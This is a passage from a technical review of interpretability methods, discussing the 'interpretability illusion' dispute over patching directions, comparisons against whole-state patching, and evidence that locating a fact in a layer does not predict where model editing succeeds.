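*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues diagnose an illusion by discarding the part of $v$ that the output weights ignore and checking whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a tiny network that copies its input $x$. Its three internal values are $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third value carries $x$ to the output, so patching that value alone is correct. Patching it from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the discarding step, so the test wrongly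 flags the patch as an illusion.

They also point out that the directions found in MLP layers changed which name the model chose at most 4.2% of the time. They think confirmed cases would reveal something real about the model's structure.

This objection weakens the diagnostic, but the basic worry remains. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. In the original name-task experiment, the suspicious MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Whatever we call the direction, the layer does not produce that effect in an ordinary run.

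Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of a part and of the remainder at right angles to it add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\text{effect}(\text{part}) + \text{effect}(\text{rest}) \approx \text{effect}(\text{whole})$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. Methods that learn a direction by rewarding a larger effect tend to find such parts. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as copying the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

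In six smaller models, copying the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 places. Learned directions produced an effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, and they worked largely by changing later attention patterns.

A direction can be valid even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Makelov and colleagues found another direction for the name task, in the residual stream, that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole stream, and their further experiments supported it. Sun and colleagues found a mild case in head 24 of layer 17 in Llama-3, where patching three directions gained slightly more than patching the whole head.

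The whole-head restoration score is the natural reference for any claim about a direction within an attention head. Whole-head patching always inserts an output that the head produced, so it cannot create a state like (1, 1). It can still combine that output with a corrupted residual stream in a way that never occurs in an ordinary run.

### Localization and editing

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested many researchers' assumption that finding where a model stores a fact would show where to change it. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they computed a restoration score for the MLP layers around each of several positions in the network. They then replaced the fact using ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, which changed the weights of one layer, and measured how much the new answer's probability rose.

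At layer 6, the method's default, facts with higher restoration scores were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration score raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing the right answer on a noisy prompt, using four editing methods. The restoration score never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

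Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for any score to predict. The result is still a problem for localization, because an edit that works at almost any layer cannot confirm that a fact is stored in the layer edited.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add. Makelov and colleagues later gave a more specific explanation, showing that such an edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction, so it can work through a dormant route whether or not the layer stores the fact. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) raise a similar possibility, which they have not tested, that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a dormant route and leave the original route in place.

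More recent attempts to use localization for control have had mixed results. In the sign-error study, steering at the located layers of Llama-3.3-70B removed correct minus signs along with wrong ones. Sun and colleagues had more success when they trained a small correction on the head that their restoration scores had ranked first in Llama-3. This substantially raised accuracy under persuasion, while the same training on a random head in that layer barely changed it. Showing that the location helped requires comparing it with the same edit made elsewhere, and one random head is a small sample for that comparison.
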